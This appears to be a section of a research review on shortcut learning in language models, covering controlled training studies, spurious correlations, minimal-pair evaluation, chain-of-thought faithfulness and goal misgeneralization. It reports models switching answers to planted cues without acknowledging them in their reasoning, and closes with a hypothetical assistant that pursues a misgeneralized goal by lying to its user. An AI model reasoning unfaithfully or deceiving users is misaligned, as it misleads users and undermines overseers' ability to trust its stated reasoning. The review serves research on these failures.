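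Even full access to a finished model's training data would not settle the question, because the model comes from one dataset and one training run, with nothing to compare it with. Mueller and colleagues found that models with more code in their pretraining data generalized better, but those models also differed in other ways. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, add that the cues in natural documents usually point to the same answer. A model's preference for one cue could therefore come from any other cue that happened to accompany the right answer.

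Researchers can avoid these problems by training models themselves. They change one property of the data, keep the rest the same, and train several copies of the model on each version with different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights. If models trained on different versions behave differently, the change in the data is the likely cause. But most of the models in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

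### Sentences that decide which rule a model learns

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small models from scratch on the two grammatical tasks that Mueller and colleagues gave to prompted models. In question formation, every training question fit both the structural rule (move the main auxiliary verb) and the positional rule (move the first one). The models also had to copy ordinary statements, and the researchers varied only these:

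- no statements to copy
- statements with a clause at the end, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait"
- statements with a clause between subject and verb, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"

All the models got perfect scores on new questions that fit both rules. When trained without the third kind of statement, none of them learned the structural rule with any of 50 random seeds. When trained with only the third kind, they strongly favoured the structural rule. Qin and colleagues explain that nearby words no longer identify a verb's subject when a clause comes between them, so tracking sentence structure helps the model.

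The copied statements contained no questions, so they never contradicted the positional rule. In the Bayesian account, they changed the model's prior odds without adding evidence about how to form a question. Training data can therefore create or remove a preference for a shortcut even without labelled counterexamples.

But the data did not fully determine the result. When 10% of the statements had the clause at the end and the rest had it in the middle, the models that settled on a rule scored close to either 100% or 0% on questions where only the structural rule gives the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split across 80 seeds, even when all the statements favoured the structural rule.

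### Generalizing by rule or by similarity

Those models stored their rule in their weights, while a prompted model has to find one in its context. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The paper distinguishes two ways to classify a new item. Rule-based generalization uses only the few features needed to separate the categories. Exemplar-based generalization compares the item with earlier examples on all their features and chooses the label of the most similar ones.

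They adapted their test from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021). In one version, a red triangle and a red square are both labelled "hib", a blue square is labelled "fep", and the model has to label a blue triangle. Colour predicts all three labels, so a rule-based learner answers "fep", as people typically do. An exemplar-based learner is undecided, because the blue triangle shares its shape with a "hib" and its colour with a "fep".

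Shape is a little like a shortcut feature here, since an exemplar-based learner gives it weight even though colour explains everything. But rule-based learners can use shortcuts too. For example, a learner could adopt the rule "same words, therefore entailed", which needs only one feature, if it fit all the examples.

Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers on pairs of number lists instead of colours and shapes, so that neither feature started with an advantage.

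| Source of the labels | Training | Answer for the new combination |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same labels throughout, with an uninformative context | Always followed the rule |
| Context | New random labels in each sequence, which either method could handle | Split evenly between the two labels |
| Context | Sequences whose correct answer required the rule | Always followed the rule |

The last two rows differ only in the training sequences, so these caused the change from similarity to rules.

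The researchers then gave the colour and shape test to a language model with 70 billion parameters. Because it already preferred colour, they measured how much its answers changed when the examples made colour or shape the predictive feature. The model generalized partly by rule whichever feature was predictive. A 7-billion-parameter model relied less on rules, and a 1-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on similarity.

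Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains rule-like patterns that only larger models pick up. Their experiment with the small transformers makes this plausible, but they did not vary the text used to pretrain the language models. Making the small transformers larger had no such effect. They did not test how the language models generalize from their weights, since that would have required retraining them on controlled data.

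### Training an in-context learner when a shortcut is present

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) asked in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* whether training could teach a transformer to classify from examples in its context without using a shortcut feature. Their main dataset was Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, waterbirds are usually on water and landbirds on land, so the background is a shortcut feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

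Harutyunyan and colleagues used an existing image model to turn each image into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million sequences of labelled images. In the ordinary method, the transformer predicts the label of each image from the labelled images before it. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

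Ordinary training caused two problems. First, the model did not use its context. Because the task was the same in every sequence, the model could store it in its weights. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four examples and 84.8% with 512, so the extra examples did not help. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) also studied learning from context and from memory. They found that 530 people and a set of transformers responded very similarly to changes in how varied and repetitive their training examples were.

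The second problem was that the model used the background. The images it had to label during training came from the same data as the examples, so the background predicted their labels equally well and training rewarded the shortcut.

Harutyunyan and colleagues made a change to address each problem:

1. They shuffled the order of the 768 numbers, using the same order for all images in a sequence but a new one for each sequence. A fixed link between certain numbers and a label no longer worked, so the model had to use the examples.
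2. After each labelled image, they inserted a query image for the model to classify, and trained it only on its answers to these queries. All four combinations of bird and background were equally common among the queries. The background still predicted the labels of the examples, but it was useless for the queries.

A query followed every example, so the model trained on contexts of every length at once. It had no access to earlier queries when it processed the rest of the sequence. This method requires researchers to know which feature is the shortcut and to record its value for every training image.

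### Standard training and GroupDRO

The researchers compared their in-context learner with methods that train a new classifier on the examples. Standard training is also called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. GroupDRO, or group distributionally robust optimization, divides the examples into groups and minimizes the average loss of the group with the highest loss:

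$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Suppose 5% of images have an unusual background. A classifier that uses the background might have a loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 2.0 on unusual ones, for an average of 0.195. One that uses the bird might have a loss of 0.25 on both. ERM prefers the first classifier, while GroupDRO prefers the second.

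GroupDRO does not always improve worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, grouping examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation. After long training, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with GroupDRO. Both models fit almost every training example, so GroupDRO had hardly any loss left to reduce in the worst group. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with ERM and 77.7% with GroupDRO.

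The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with 512 examples. Harutyunyan and colleagues made a harder version of Waterbirds by adding a strong background signal to the numbers for each image. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the shortcut feature is the person's sex. In their version of MNLI, the task is to recognize contradictions, and the shortcut feature is a negation in the hypothesis.

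| Method | Waterbirds | Harder Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context, ordinary training | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 | 84.1 |
| In-context, shuffling only | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 | 87.5 |
| In-context, shuffling and balanced queries | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| ERM | 88.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 | 87.2 |

Shuffling was enough on the original Waterbirds because the image model encoded much more about the birds than about the backgrounds. The balanced queries made a large difference on the harder version of Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the shortcut was easier to use.

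The MNLI result provides little evidence about language. The last four methods are within about half a point of each other, and shuffling did less to stop the model from storing this task in its weights. The in-context learner already scored 85.8% with only two examples.

The comparison also favours the in-context learner, which had trained on millions of sequences from the same dataset before the test. ERM and GroupDRO started with only the 512 examples. When GroupDRO used the whole Waterbirds training set, it scored 92.4%, about the same as the in-context learner.

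### Learning to ignore one background

The model trained on Waterbirds had not learned a general way to avoid shortcuts. It could classify other kinds of animals from examples when the researchers had planted no shortcut, and swapping the labels lowered its worst-group accuracy by only about 5 points. But on the harder version of Waterbirds, it got every image with the usual background right and every image with the unusual background wrong, as if it were following the shortcut.

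Harutyunyan and colleagues then asked the same model to classify the backgrounds and ignore the birds. Its overall accuracy was 54.4%, or 58.5% when the examples contained no correlation between bird and background. Information about the background, measured in the model's internal activity, declined from layer to layer. The model had apparently learned to discard this particular background information regardless of the examples.

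To get a more general learner, the researchers created many tasks from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. For each sequence, they chose two of 191 categories and a random subset of the numbers representing each image. In 10% of the examples from each category, they replaced those numbers with the ones from an image of the other category. The chosen numbers therefore predicted the label in the other 90% of examples, like the background in Waterbirds. Because the shortcut changed with every sequence, the model could not succeed by ignoring one fixed feature.

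The best version also marked which examples had the usual link between shortcut and label. A quarter of its queries repeated an image from the context, to encourage the model to copy the label from there. The table compares this version with the standard methods, using 256 examples. It shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for iNaturalist, where it shows accuracy on the rarer groups.

| Method | New iNaturalist categories | Waterbirds | Harder Waterbirds |
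|---|---|---|---|
| In-context, trained on varied tasks | 99.0 | 92.2 | 2.3 |
| ERM | 98.2 | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | 98.9 | 89.8 | 78.6 |

The learner did as well on Waterbirds as the one trained on Waterbirds itself, but it failed almost completely on the harder version. It worked until the added background signal was about 40% as strong as the image information. Without shuffling, learners trained on the varied tasks scored about 60% on the harder version, and the researchers do not know why shuffling lowered the score. All the training shortcuts were of one type, so the model may have learned to handle only that type.

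*Entangled by Design* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that learn from tables of data in their context. When a hidden factor creates a spurious correlation in the table, even models that are otherwise close to optimal systematically use the wrong signal.

### When a shortcut gives way to a more general mechanism

The balanced queries penalized the shortcut from the start, whereas Liao and Liang studied a model that first adopts a shortcut and later drops it. They measured how the training documents affect the timing. Put in ordinary words, one of their artificial documents might contain three statements that a ticket costs 4, a later statement that it costs 5, and then a question about the price. The correct answer is always the latest value. Statements about other items fill the rest.

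They trained models with 26 million parameters on 25 kinds of documents, using three seeds for each. They varied how often the old value appeared and how far the latest value was from the question. Early in training, many models copied the value at a fixed distance from the end. If the latest value can be one, two or three statements back, this shortcut is right at most a third of the time. Models trained on such documents stayed within 2% of that limit until they suddenly learned to look up the value of the item in the question. By the end, all 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate.

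The switch came earlier when the old value appeared more often. With three repetitions, it took 4,220 to 6,100 training steps, averaged over the different distances. With five, it took 1,740 to 2,660, with eight, 740 to 1,180, and with twelve or more, about 400. With only two, the models did not learn retrieval within 16,000 steps at four of the five distances. Liao and Liang suggest that retrieval and the shortcut compete to reduce the loss, but they did not isolate this process. Documents with more repetitions also had room for fewer other items, which may explain some of the effect.

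This shortcut failed on at least two thirds of the training documents, so training pushed the model strongly away from it. The overlap shortcut is right for about nine in ten MNLI training pairs with complete overlap, so training on MNLI pushes a model away from it much less.

In the documents, "choose the most recent value" and "choose the rarest value" also always gave the same answer, because the latest value appeared once and the old value several times. To see which rule a model used, the researchers edited documents so that the old value was the rare one and the latest value was still correct. They then checked whether the model moved towards the old value, as it would if it used the rarity rule.

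For one kind of document, it did so in 10%, 48% and 98% of cases, depending on the seed. For 13 of the 25 kinds, the share differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. More repetition made the rarity rule more influential on average, at least up to twelve repetitions, but it did not determine what an individual model would do. The data reliably affected when the models learned retrieval, but it did not determine which of two equally successful rules they used.

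### Sentence patterns that signal a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples that asked for facts such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. The models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment concerns shortcuts learned from the fine-tuning data. Each type of fact had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so only this sequence indicated the type of fact.

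The researchers then asked for the same facts using either the usual pattern or one from another subject. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the whole prompt. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' percentage accuracy, first with the usual subject's wording and then with another subject's.

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
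|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

Using a neutral pattern from another subject cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, even though it should not change the answer. Substituting antonyms changed the meaning but hardly affected accuracy when the pattern was the usual one for the subject. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned to associate patterns with subjects, and that neither size nor instruction tuning prevented this.

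The results with random words complicate that conclusion. Those prompts kept the same sequence of parts of speech, but accuracy was at most 24%, so the sequence alone was not enough to produce the answer. The models may have relied on a combination of the pattern and familiar phrasing. The main comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned with every pattern spread evenly across the subjects. Including one would show how much of the loss came from the planted correlation.

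### From small models to commercial ones

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models for the same effect, with prompts based on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning tasks. When words in the prompts for classifying tweets by sentiment were replaced with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate with patterns classed as familiar and 48% accurate with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on this data. They did not test any reasoning models.

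This test has another problem, which also affects OLMo 2. The researchers could not tell exactly which patterns each model had seen with which inputs, so they classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. But a model will usually do better on a reworded prompt if it got the original right, whether or not it learned a spurious correlation, so the drop is weak evidence about training data.

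The causal evidence is strongest for small models trained from scratch. Changing their training data changed which grammatical rule they learned, whether their generalization from context was rule-based, and when they stopped using a shortcut. None of these experiments pretrained a large language model on two versions of the same text, so it is still an extrapolation to say that PaLM's 38-point gap on HANS came from its pretraining text, or that training on code made some models better at grammar.

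This extrapolation is risky because the same data can affect small and large models differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, three-layer models trained on one mixture of sentences scored around 70% on the questions that require the structural rule. Most six-layer models trained on the same mixture scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that a larger transformer scored 55.5% on CelebA, while the smaller one scored 68.5%, though they suspect they had not adjusted the larger model's training settings properly.

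The variation between seeds also matters for developers who know exactly what their models trained on. If two rules fit all the training data, developers may not be able to tell from one training run which rule the model will learn in the next. They would have to train several copies to find out, which is practical for a model with 26 million parameters but very expensive for one the size of PaLM.

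## When a correct answer shows the intended capability

Developers who can't afford to train several copies of a large model have to infer from its behavior which rule it learned. They can infer little from a correct answer alone, because a shortcut may have produced it. They also need to know how the answer would change if the input changed.

### Answering for the intended reason

A model answers a question for the intended reason if its answer is right and meets two conditions:

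- When the intended feature changes so that a different answer becomes right, the model switches to that answer, even though the shortcut features stay the same.
- When only a shortcut feature changes, the model's answer stays the same.

In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$ and $y(x)$ the right answer. Let $E_I(x)$ contain the edited versions of $x$ that change the right answer but no shortcut feature, and $E_S(x)$ those that change only shortcut features. The model answers $x$ for the intended reason if $f(x) = y(x)$ and

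$$f(x') = y(x') \neq y(x) \ \text{ for all } x' \in E_I(x), \qquad f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ for all } x' \in E_S(x)$$

In a variant of the president and doctor example, the verb is "met." If the president met the doctor, then the doctor also met the president, so the swapped sentence follows from the original.

| Premise | Hypothesis | What changed | Right answer | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
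| The president met the doctor | The doctor met the president | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The president advised the doctor | The doctor advised the president | Intended feature | No | Yes |
| The president and the doctor held a meeting | The doctor met the president | Overlap | Yes | No |

A model that follows overlap gets the original pair right and both edited pairs wrong. A model that always answers "Yes" keeps the same answer when the overlap changes, but is wrong when the right answer becomes "No".

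### Why accuracy is not enough

AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Puzzles from ConceptARC, a test of abstract reasoning, show how the two can differ. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a change to a grid of coloured cells, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the resulting grid. With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw pictures. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

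In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by their number codes and choose the second smallest. The rule fit the examples and gave the right answer. The codes are arbitrary, though, so renumbering the colours could change Claude's answer without changing the puzzle.

Accuracy can also underestimate a model's capability. When the models were given the puzzles as images, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% at the same effort setting without tools, yet a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones, often paired with an incorrect grid.

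A more direct test is to edit the question. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gave models chains of arithmetic, then changed one intermediate value and calculated the new right answer. Qwen3.8-max got all 20 of its original problems right but only 12 of the edited versions. On a larger set, GLM-5.3 got 51.5% of 1,000 originals right, and answered the edited version correctly for 58.1% of those. A correct answer to the original is therefore poor evidence that a model will get the edited version right. A failure on the edited version doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since it could have made an arithmetic mistake or given an unreadable answer.

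A small gap on one challenge set is also limited evidence, because it covers only the shortcuts in that set. GPT-3, for example, avoided the lexical-overlap shortcut on HANS but not the constituent one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) compared 45,402 responses to the same graduate economics tasks with and without a red herring. The models' ranking by accuracy differed from their ranking by how much the red herring affected them. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall but lost as much accuracy to the red herring as models with no reasoning mode.

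### Several shortcuts that cover the whole test

The definition is harder to apply to a model with several shortcuts that together handle every test item. Imagine a model that uses these rules in order:

1. If the premise begins with "If", answer "No".
2. If the first noun in the premise differs from the first noun in the hypothesis, answer "No".
3. If the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, answer "Yes".

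| Premise | Hypothesis | In the test? | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president advised the doctor | The doctor advised the president | Yes | No | No |
| The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced | Yes | No | No |
| If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | Yes | No | No |
| The doctor and the actor danced | The doctor danced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
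| The president met the doctor | The doctor met the president | No | Yes | No |
| Unless the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | No | No | Yes |

The model scores 100% on both labels in the test. It also meets the definition if researchers count only edits that turn one test item into another. The edits therefore have to cover all the inputs on which someone claims the model has the capability. BERT showed a similar weakness after training on HANS-style pairs.

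If the model had enough rules to handle every pair of English sentences, its answers would match those of a model that understood entailment, and it seems reasonable to credit it with the capability. A grammar is also a large set of rules. Anyone who still denied that the model had the capability would presumably expect it to fail on some pair, and could be asked for an example.

Shortcuts can also hide each other. Suppose a model answers "Yes" if the hypothesis is short or shares all its words with the premise. If a hypothesis meets both conditions, the answer stays "Yes" when it is reworded, because it is still short, and when it is lengthened with words from the premise, because the overlap remains. Testing one shortcut at a time would miss both. Changing "met" to "advised" would expose the problem, because the right answer becomes "No" while both shortcuts still give "Yes". This edit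 works even if the researcher hasn't thought of length as a shortcut.

### From a good score to a capability

The usual inference from a challenge set to a capability has several steps:

1. The model scores well on the challenge set.
2. It therefore does well both where the shortcut works and where it fails.
3. It works out the answers and does not remember them from pretraining.
4. It therefore doesn't rely on shortcuts.
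5. It therefore has the capability and will do well on new inputs.

The step from 1 to 2 fails when an average combines opposite errors. In Mueller and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 97% and 64% on the two halves of HANS, which averages to about 80% and looks respectable. In a more extreme case from *SenseMath* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether arithmetic problems allowed a quicker method, and it answered "Yes" every time. It was therefore right on 100% of the problems where a quicker method clearly helped and 0% of the controls. Reporting scores for each label would expose these errors. Scores for each type of item are better still, since a model can also be too ready to answer "Yes" on one grammatical construction and "No" on another.

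Step 3 is doubtful for any older public dataset, including HANS. It is hard to tell whether a model has memorized a test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each inference pair and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it, but the model could usually copy the word from the other sentence. The model also did well on parts of ANLI built from Wikipedia, apparently because it knew the Wikipedia passages. OLMo's pretraining data contained many of those passages but few of the test items.

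Writing new test items avoids direct memorization, but the new items may be too similar to the old ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on reworded versions of a benchmark's items. Scores rose even on items in that benchmark with no reworded version in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. New pairs generated from the HANS templates could therefore overstate a model's grasp of entailment, and constructions that HANS lacks would be a better test.

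The inference to step 4 is the weakest, because a challenge set tests only the shortcuts its designers knew about. A model could avoid all three shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues targeted in HANS and still rely on hypothesis length or some feature nobody has identified.

Minimal pairs help with this. They are pairs of test items that differ as little as possible but have different right answers, such as the "met" and "advised" examples. A feature that is the same in both items cannot explain why a model gets both right, so the researcher doesn't need a complete list of shortcuts. Scoring should require both answers to be right. With two labels, random guessing then gets 25% of pairs right, and always answering "Yes" gets none right.

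But the items still have to differ in something, and a model could learn a list of verbs like "met" without understanding why they matter. Language models can also be poor checkers of the pairs. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), three such checkers caught few of the pairs that people reject. The pairs they did flag tended to be hard for other models, so removing them made the benchmark easier. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

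Step 5 depends on how far the new inputs differ from the tested ones. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that tasks in invented languages were difficult for models with strong benchmark results. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks don't require the ability they are supposed to measure. New items, minimal pairs and separate scores can support a claim about the kinds of input they cover, but they can't establish a claim about all inputs.

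### Does a model's reasoning reveal the shortcut?

A model's written reasoning can be plausible but false, so reading it is not a reliable substitute for these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's internal activity combined calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as people learn to do at school. If its answer changes correctly with the numbers, the model can add, so its wrong description of the method doesn't mean that it answered for the wrong reason in the sense defined above.

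Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models mention a planted shortcut. They put easy multiple-choice questions in the prompt as demonstrations, with a black square next to each right answer. In the test question, they put the square next to an option that could be wrong. When the square made the model switch to the marked option, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged this influence. Just repeating the text of the cue did not count.

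All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the switching rate multiplied by the share of switches that the model did not acknowledge.

| Model | Switched to the marked option | Acknowledged the square, among switches | Switched without acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 1 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.4 | 1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.9 | 25 | 10 |
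| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.6 | 35 | 14 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 15.8 | 17 | 13 |

The last three are reasoning models, which acknowledged the square much more often but still left most of their switches unexplained. Gemini had the highest acknowledgement rate but switched silently about as often as GPT-4o, because it followed the square more often. A neutral change to the prompt switched only 1% to 4% of answers, so chance explains few of these cases.

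The lack of an acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that a model did not use a shortcut. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that R1 followed the square on some question. When R1 does follow the square, its output doesn't acknowledge this about 75% of the time. If the output never contains a false acknowledgement, the lack of one lowers the probability only to 43%. For Claude, the probability falls to 49%. An acknowledgement is much more informative, though it isn't conclusive.

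R1 acknowledged the cue's influence in 59% of its switched answers when the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, but in none when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?" Telling the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors didn't significantly increase how often they acknowledged the cue. Chua and Evans suspect that training is partly responsible, since GPT-4o, acting as a grader, usually preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. These models are now old, and the wording of the judge's instructions affected the absolute rates.

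Reasoning can also have little influence on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model's reasoning after each step and sampled 50 continuations. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue favouring one verdict. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the cue but only 15% with it, so with the cue the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began.

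In a separate test on mathematics, Du and colleagues trained other models to identify consequential steps from the text alone. These models did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when it was right, which is when a researcher most needs to know whether the reasoning mattered.

A model's explanation is more useful when it makes a testable prediction. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues found that a model's output grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. A researcher can apply such a rule to new puzzles and check whether the model's answers follow it. On HANS, by contrast, reasoning that only described each sentence's grammar often widened the shortcut gap.

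### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can train a model not to follow misleading cues. One method, consistency training, teaches the model to give the same answer with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of this training on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each version matches the model's output text, its internal activations, its attention to different parts of the prompt, or how often it chooses the suggested answer.

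All four methods made Llama less likely to follow wrong suggestions. On ordinary test questions that the untrained Llama answered correctly by itself, a wrong suggestion changed its answer to the suggested one 56% of the time. After training, this fell to between 4% and 35%, depending on the method. Someone who tested only with wrong suggestions would conclude that the training had worked.

The researchers also tried correct suggestions and moved the suggestion to other parts of the prompt. The table gives Llama's results as percentages. The two middle columns use the same questions, all ones Llama got wrong without help, and put the suggestion before the answer options. The last two columns show how much of the harm from wrong suggestions the training removed.

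| What the training matches | Followed correct suggestion | Followed wrong suggestion | Harm removed, suggestion first | Harm removed, suggestion last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 | 72 | −21 |
| Internal activations | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 | 93 | 7 |
| Attention | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 | 92 | 5 |
| Answer rates | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 | 97 | 62 |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give suggestions less weight, not when to trust them. Testing only wrong suggestions would not have shown this, because a model that ignores every suggestion and a model that judges each one well would both resist the wrong ones.

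Whether ignoring correct suggestions is a fault depends on the task. If the model is supposed to answer from the question alone, its answer should not depend on a bare suggestion, which is a shortcut feature. Training also rewarded ignoring suggestions, since 80% of them were wrong. But if a user wants the model to take good advice, the quality of the advice is part of the intended feature, and the trained models did badly.

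The dependence on position is a fault on either view. Training always put the suggestion before the question, and three of the four methods did little or nothing for Llama when the suggestion came at the end. Training with suggestions in several positions reduced this problem, but the models still did not distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. Making the training answers depend on whether the suggestion was right did not help much either, and mostly weakened the effect of training as a whole.

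Other results looked better or more neutral than they were. After training to match answer rates, Gemma chose D on 54% of questions that had no suggestion, which made it seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C. After training to match output text, Llama's average rate of following five other kinds of cue stayed at 42%, but it followed a planted earlier answer less often (58%, down from 75%) and a misleading argument more often (74%, up from 51%).

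Gupta and colleagues also found that, before training, a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the prompt) carried much of the cue's influence to the answer. This mechanism was still in use after training, since resetting these heads to their values without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that cues caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The study covers only two fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

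### Cue following in models from 2026

Pan and Pan took some early measurements on newer models. They included an answer, sometimes a wrong one, with their arithmetic problems and varied how the prompt presented it. When the prompt pushed the model towards that answer, for instance by appealing to authority, they detected GLM-5.3 using it in 5 of 50 problems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in none of 50. When the wording was neutral, they did not detect GLM-5.3 using it at all.

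In a later test, the prompt included an instruction to rely on a "definitive" value. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed it in all 12 cases where the value was wrong, and answered all 12 incorrectly. Given the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the wrong value in 6 of 6 cases, Kimi K3 in 2 of 6 and GLM-5.2 in none of 5. When the prompt instead presented the value as other people's answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it in all 4 cases.

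These samples are very small. Pan and Pan give a 95% interval of 4% to 21% for GLM-5.3. By the same method, the interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro starts at 76% with the instruction and ends at 49% without it. The two ranges don't overlap, so the wording probably mattered, but the results aren't enough to rank the models. Following an explicit instruction to use a value is also closer to obedience than to learning a shortcut.

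In all five cases where the detector found GLM-5.3 using a stated answer, that answer was correct. The detector counted a use only if the reasoning mentioned the stated answer, so it would have missed any silent use. It could also have counted cases where the model mentioned the value but calculated the result independently. In 25 other cases, the prompt told models to defer to a correct value, and none of them mentioned an instruction to skip the calculation. The models would have given the same answer whether they calculated it or copied it, and only changing the problem but not the stated value could show which they had done.

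## What the results imply about learned goals

The shortcuts described so far produce wrong answers to single questions. An AI system that takes many actions can also learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues a goal in new situations that matched the intended goal only during learning. If prompted models were better at avoiding shortcuts, goals given in a prompt might also be safer than goals trained into a model, but that conclusion requires several further assumptions, some of them doubtful.

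### A wrong rule that guides many actions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world. The agent trained with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. A bot that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the bot. Shah and colleagues then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

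The explanation is much the same as for a shortcut. Following the bot and visiting the spheres in the right order both earned high rewards in training, so the rewards did not determine which one the agent would learn. The rewards were specified correctly, because the agent received them only for reaching the correct next sphere.

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but competently does something else. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

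Fine-tuned BERT almost meets this definition on HANS, where it was very good at a different task, matching words. But it needed 30,000 extra training pairs to learn the right answers, so the tuning was not quick.

The comparison with shortcuts is limited because an agent that learns the wrong goal can fail in ways that a model that only labels sentence pairs cannot. BERT's mistake ends when it gives a label, while the agent used its skill at getting around obstacles to keep following the wrong bot. A more capable system might also work around people who try to correct it. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, an AI assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book a restaurant whenever Alice wanted to see a friend. When she later asks for a video call instead, the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

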